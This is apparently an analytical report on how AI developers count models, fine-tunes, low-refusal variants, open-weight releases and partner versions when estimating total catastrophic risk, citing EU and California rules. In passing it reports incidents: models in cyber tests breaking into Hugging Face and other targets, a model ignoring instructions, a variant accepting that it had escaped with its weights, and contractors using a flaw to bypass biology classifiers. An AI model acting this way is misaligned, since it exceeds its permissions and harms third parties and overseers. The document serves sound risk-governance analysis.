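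The chance that two or more of the systems cause a catastrophe in the same year could be anywhere from zero to about 0.33%. To narrow that range, the developer would need to list the flaws and safeguards that the systems share, then estimate how likely each flaw is to cause a catastrophe and how likely each safeguard is to fail.

Errors in the individual estimates probably create more uncertainty than overlap does. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total could be as low as 0.1% or as high as about 2%. The developer might learn more about its total risk by studying its internal model, which accounts for nearly half of the sum, than by working out how the four risks overlap.

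## Which systems belong in the count

If a developer's list of systems leaves out a fine-tune or an internal version, its published total could be much too low even if the risk estimate for every listed system is correct. Figures for single models also depend on the list, since someone has to decide which versions count as the same model.

Suppose a developer trains a model and later updates it twice. A customer fine-tunes the second update for its own business. The developer also makes a version that refuses fewer requests, which its staff use to test what the model could do without its safeguards. All five stay in use, with these invented risks:

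| System | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05% |
| First update | 0.06% |
| Second update | 0.10% |
| Customer's fine-tune | 0.02% |
| Version with fewer refusals | 0.07% |

If the developer treats all five systems as one model, and their risks are independent, that model has a risk of about 0.3% a year. If it treats them as five models, none has a risk above 0.1%. With a limit of 0.2% per model, the developer would exceed the limit in the first case but not in the second, although the systems are the same.

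The total risk is about 0.3% if the developer counts all five versions, whatever it calls them. If it counts only the three it released to the public, the total is 0.21%.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

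According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, anything the original developer later does to its model, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Presumably, the developer creates a new model only by training one from scratch. A developer could therefore make a model far more capable over two years of updates and still have one model.

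A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the company doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

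If the original training took 3 × 10^26 operations, a customer that knew this could use up to 10^26 before it became a provider. A customer that didn't know would become one at the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth as much. Few customers train at either scale, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third threshold as high enough to exclude most fine-tuning.

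Computing power is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a modified model has become, though it is a reasonable guide to how much more the model can do. For example, training a model to refuse less takes little computing power compared with training the original model. The Commission could still decide that a small modification had significantly changed a model's risk, because the one-third test is only an indication. But a customer that checked only how much computing power it had used would probably never consider whether the risk had changed.

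California's SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it sets no numerical threshold and doesn't define "substantially". The wording could cover a small fine-tune that removes most of a model's refusals, which the European computing test would miss. But one developer might apply it to every numbered update and another only to major ones.

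In February, Anthropic wrote its own test for when its sabotage analysis would stop applying to later models. One trigger was a model with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the last covered model in significant use, or with gains equivalent to five times the computing power. This test also measures training, so removing a model's refusals wouldn't trigger it.

Applied to the five systems in the example, the two sets of rules give different counts:

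| System | EU guidelines | New report under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | One model | Yes |
| First update | Same model | If the change is substantial |
| Second update | Same model | If the change is substantial |
| Customer's fine-tune | Same model, unless the customer passes the threshold | If the change is substantial and the developer deploys it |
| Version with fewer refusals | Same model | No, because it stays inside the company |
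| Count | One, or two if the customer passes the threshold | One to four |

Developers that follow the European code of practice must consider versions with few safeguards when they assess the model, so the European count is less lenient than it looks. Readers would still need to know whether a single figure gives the risk of the worst version or of all the versions together. In the example, the worst version has a risk of 0.1%, and all the versions together have a risk of about 0.3%.

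### One set of weights, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards, but only a small group of vetted partners can use it.

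When a request in Anthropic's apps sets off one of Fable 5's classifiers, the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. A single figure for cyber misuse of the weights that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

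However, Fable 5 isn't safer in every respect. Because Fable 5 is widely available, Anthropic had to consider whether a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments, neither of which it had to consider for Mythos Preview. And anyone who stole the weights would get the full capabilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that a determined, sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards.

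The right unit therefore depends on the threat:

- For theft, a developer should count each set of weights once.
- For misuse, it should count each combination of model, filters and group of users.
- For misalignment, it should count each setting in which the model works, and consider what the model can reach there.

Because of the fallback, Fable 5's behaviour also depends on another model. When Anthropic releases a new Opus model, people who set off Fable 5's classifiers start getting answers from the new model, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed.

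Safeguards can change just as quickly. By 11 June, two days after the date on the system card, Anthropic had changed how the safeguards against frontier AI development behaved. It later retrained the biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes checks that the new classifier still generally caught harmful material. Neither change would have shown up in a list of models.

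Treating every adjustment as a new system would be impractical. In February, Anthropic reported that it had repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them harder to defeat and cheaper to run. Before a significant change, it generally ran a dedicated bug bounty, paying outsiders to try to break the new version. A developer could update its risk estimates whenever a change was big enough to need a bug bounty.

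### Versions with fewer refusals

For each production model it tests, Anthropic also makes a version that refuses less often, so a list of ten production models would leave out at least ten others. Staff use these versions to measure dangerous capabilities, train classifiers and simulate users with dangerous knowledge. They don't generally use them for coding or give them comparable opportunities for sabotage.

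For its February report, Anthropic ran brief behavioural tests on one of them. The report names the parent model as Opus 4.5 in one paragraph and Opus 4.6 in the next heading, which suggests how easily variants get mixed up. The model refused almost nothing, even when its instructions told it to refuse. It was also much more willing to go along with instructions that said it had already escaped with its own weights. Measures of deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the low range of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic found no clear attempts to sabotage the tests.

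Claude Gov, a lightly fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work, cooperated much more often with tasks that Anthropic would normally treat as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Its scores for deception and sabotage barely changed. Anthropic could reasonably give Claude Gov little attention in its sabotage chapter, but leaving it out of an estimate of misuse would be much harder to justify.

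### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both were running without their usual safeguards, so neither version was available to the public.

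METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in the test, of which about 700 joined the attack. A list of models would have had two entries for this test, which would be enough to assess a shared flaw in training but not to show how much the agents could do together.

A report on the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol could have warned readers about the model's cyber skills, but there would have been no obvious reason to include a later test that used hundreds of copies without safeguards. The unreleased model had no release report. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

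A company-wide report is a better place to cover such tests, but only if it describes how the company evaluates its models. Even then, until OpenAI knew about the incident, the report could have described only the danger. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, the attack took place on 11–13 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

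To include the test in a numeric total, OpenAI would have needed a separate estimate for evaluations without safeguards. The break-in might not have counted as a catastrophe under any reasonable definition. One commentator quoted in Transformer thought it wouldn't even be a reportable incident under the California, New York or Illinois laws. A developer that added this kind of test to its list only after a reportable incident would be adding it too late.

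OpenAI disclosed the main incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Transformer also describes another unreleased OpenAI model, which the company withdrew from internal use after the model ignored instructions, and restored after improving its safeguards. If a report's coverage date had fallen while this second model was out of use, a list of systems running on that date would have omitted it. Listing every system the company had run since the previous report would solve this.

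### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web reports that the traffic was about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, most of whom could have open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training.

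When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. These findings are fairly reassuring, but staff read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right ones.

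Anthropic still raised its rating for known types of weapons to "low" and corrected its February rating to match. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

The company-wide February report missed the gap, and a system card probably would have too, since it covers the safeguards that customers get. In the February report, Anthropic listed each model's protection level and gave derivatives the same level as the model they came from. It therefore listed Opus 4.6 as an ASL-3 model with real-time classifiers, even though one platform was running the model without any classifiers.

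The February report listed people who could use the models without these classifiers: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, a few hundred other users, and government staff with security clearances. The contractors outnumbered the non-government users on that list by about five to one. Anthropic had counted the exemptions it granted on purpose, but it later acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

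A numeric total would also have been wrong, because it would have relied on the same list. A more promising check is to compare the number of exchanges a model handles with the number its classifiers examine. The difference should match the exemptions on the list. In this case, about 133 million exchanges would have been unaccounted for.

A developer can miss a gap as easily when its list of people with access is incomplete as when its list of models is. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had used a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic closed this route the day it learned of it, but no list of authorised users would have included the contractors.

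### Retired models

Once a developer retires a model, customers can't misuse it through the developer's service, and the model can't misuse its access inside the company. Counting every retired model would also make the list long and mostly uninformative. But as long as the weights exist, someone could steal them, or the developer could bring the model back.

The risk from theft of older models overlaps heavily with the risk from theft of newer ones. A thief who can get all of a developer's weights would usually want the most capable model, so the older ones add little risk. However, an older model may be better at a particular dangerous task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 on one long virology test in Anthropic's February report, higher than the newer Opus 4.6. An older model may also be easier to steal, since Anthropic protects the weights of its ASL-2 models less strongly.

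A developer could give one theft estimate for all its stored weights and name the models that add to it.

If a misaligned model left a hidden weakness in its developer's code, the weakness would remain even after the developer deleted the model's weights. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, so there could be a lot of code to check. The developer should include this risk in its estimate for the systems that still run the code, and not count it again for the retired model.

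### Open-weight models

A developer can't recall weights it has published, so the release report matters more than usual. The report also has to cover versions of the model that refuse fewer requests. Anyone with the weights and some skill can make such versions, so publishing the weights effectively releases them too.

Open-weight models are also a strong case for a running total. Suppose a developer publishes one a year, each with an independent risk of 0.05% a year, and people keep using all of them. After five years, the total risk is about 0.25% a year. If the developer had instead offered the models only through its own service and retired each after two years, no more than two would have been running at once, and the total would have been at most about 0.1% a year.

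The main objection to counting older models is that the developer can't do anything about them. Under a cap of 0.22%, it would go over the limit in the fifth year and have nothing it could withdraw. The risk estimate may also be out of date, because by then an attacker would probably prefer a better open-weight model from another company. Removing every copy of the first model might barely reduce the risk.

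These are good reasons not to punish a developer every year for a decision it can no longer change, but they are less convincing as reasons to leave open-weight models out of the count. Every developer could give the same reasons, and then nobody would report the combined risk. A developer could list its open-weight models on a separate line of its total and count their expected future risk against its limit when it releases them. The EU exempts some open-source developers from certain documentation duties, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

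### Customers' fine-tunes

A popular model could have thousands of fine-tunes, and the developer may know little about what each one is for. The customer chose the training data and decides how to use the result, so it makes some sense to hold the customer responsible for it. The EU does this for the largest modifications. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a company whose modification of a systemic-risk model passes the computing threshold takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. If a modification of any other model passes the threshold, the company's duties cover only the modification.

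But almost no fine-tune passes that threshold. A customer whose fine-tune falls below it isn't the provider of a new model. The original developer may see no reason to assess a version that someone else made, but no one else counts these fine-tunes.

The developer is usually best placed to count fine-tuned versions of its model if they run on its own service, where it can inspect the training data and switch off a dangerous version. In February, Anthropic reported that it filtered customers' training data for harmful content and tested whether fine-tuning had weakened a model's safety training. It occasionally turned these checks off for uses it considered especially low risk.

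With checks like these, a developer could estimate the risk from all its customers' fine-tunes together. If there were 2,000 fine-tunes, 5% of them weakened the model's refusals, and automated tests caught 90% of those, ten weakened models would remain in service. The developer could check a random sample by hand to test that estimate, and separately assess any fine-tune for which it had turned off the usual checks.

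This doesn't work when a customer downloads the weights and trains them elsewhere. The developer can only include a rough allowance for such fine-tunes in its estimate for the open-weight model.

### Models that partners run

Developers give some outside organisations versions of their models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, mainly so that those organisations can test the models' abilities or use them for defensive security work. These versions are few, but their use may carry more risk than many ordinary customers' use of the public versions.

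The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July happened after a misconfigured test environment gave models unintended internet access. thezvi puts the number of times a model had such access at 141,006, including the three break-ins. That is about one break-in per 47,000 opportunities, a rate that would look negligible in a single test run. Anthropic later acknowledged that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

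A developer could object that it doesn't control its partners. An evaluator designs its own tests and may need to keep some details from the developer to stay independent. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test where the model took unauthorised actions. Government customers may not be able to tell the developer anything about how they use a model on a classified network.

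The developer still chooses which partners get access and which safeguards to remove, and it can set conditions. Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their test environments, state the limits of each exercise in the model's instructions, and monitor runs as they happen. It was working on similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5. These conditions should reduce the risk, but the remaining risk still belongs in the total.

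Partner access can also affect when a developer has to publish a report. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover "publicly deployed" models, and Mythos Preview first went to a limited group of launch partners. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a blog post about version 3.0 of the policy, argues that Anthropic never defined what counts as a public release. It argues that no principled definition would include a later release to 40 more organisations but exclude the first release, and points out that the launch partners' products reach most of the internet.

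A rule based on the number of partners would be easy to apply, but it would ignore how many people each partner could expose to a mistake. One large software company could expose more people than 40 small ones. A developer that can't estimate the risk from a partner's use could at least publish how many organisations have each model without its usual safeguards, which safeguards are missing, and whether anyone monitors the model while it runs.
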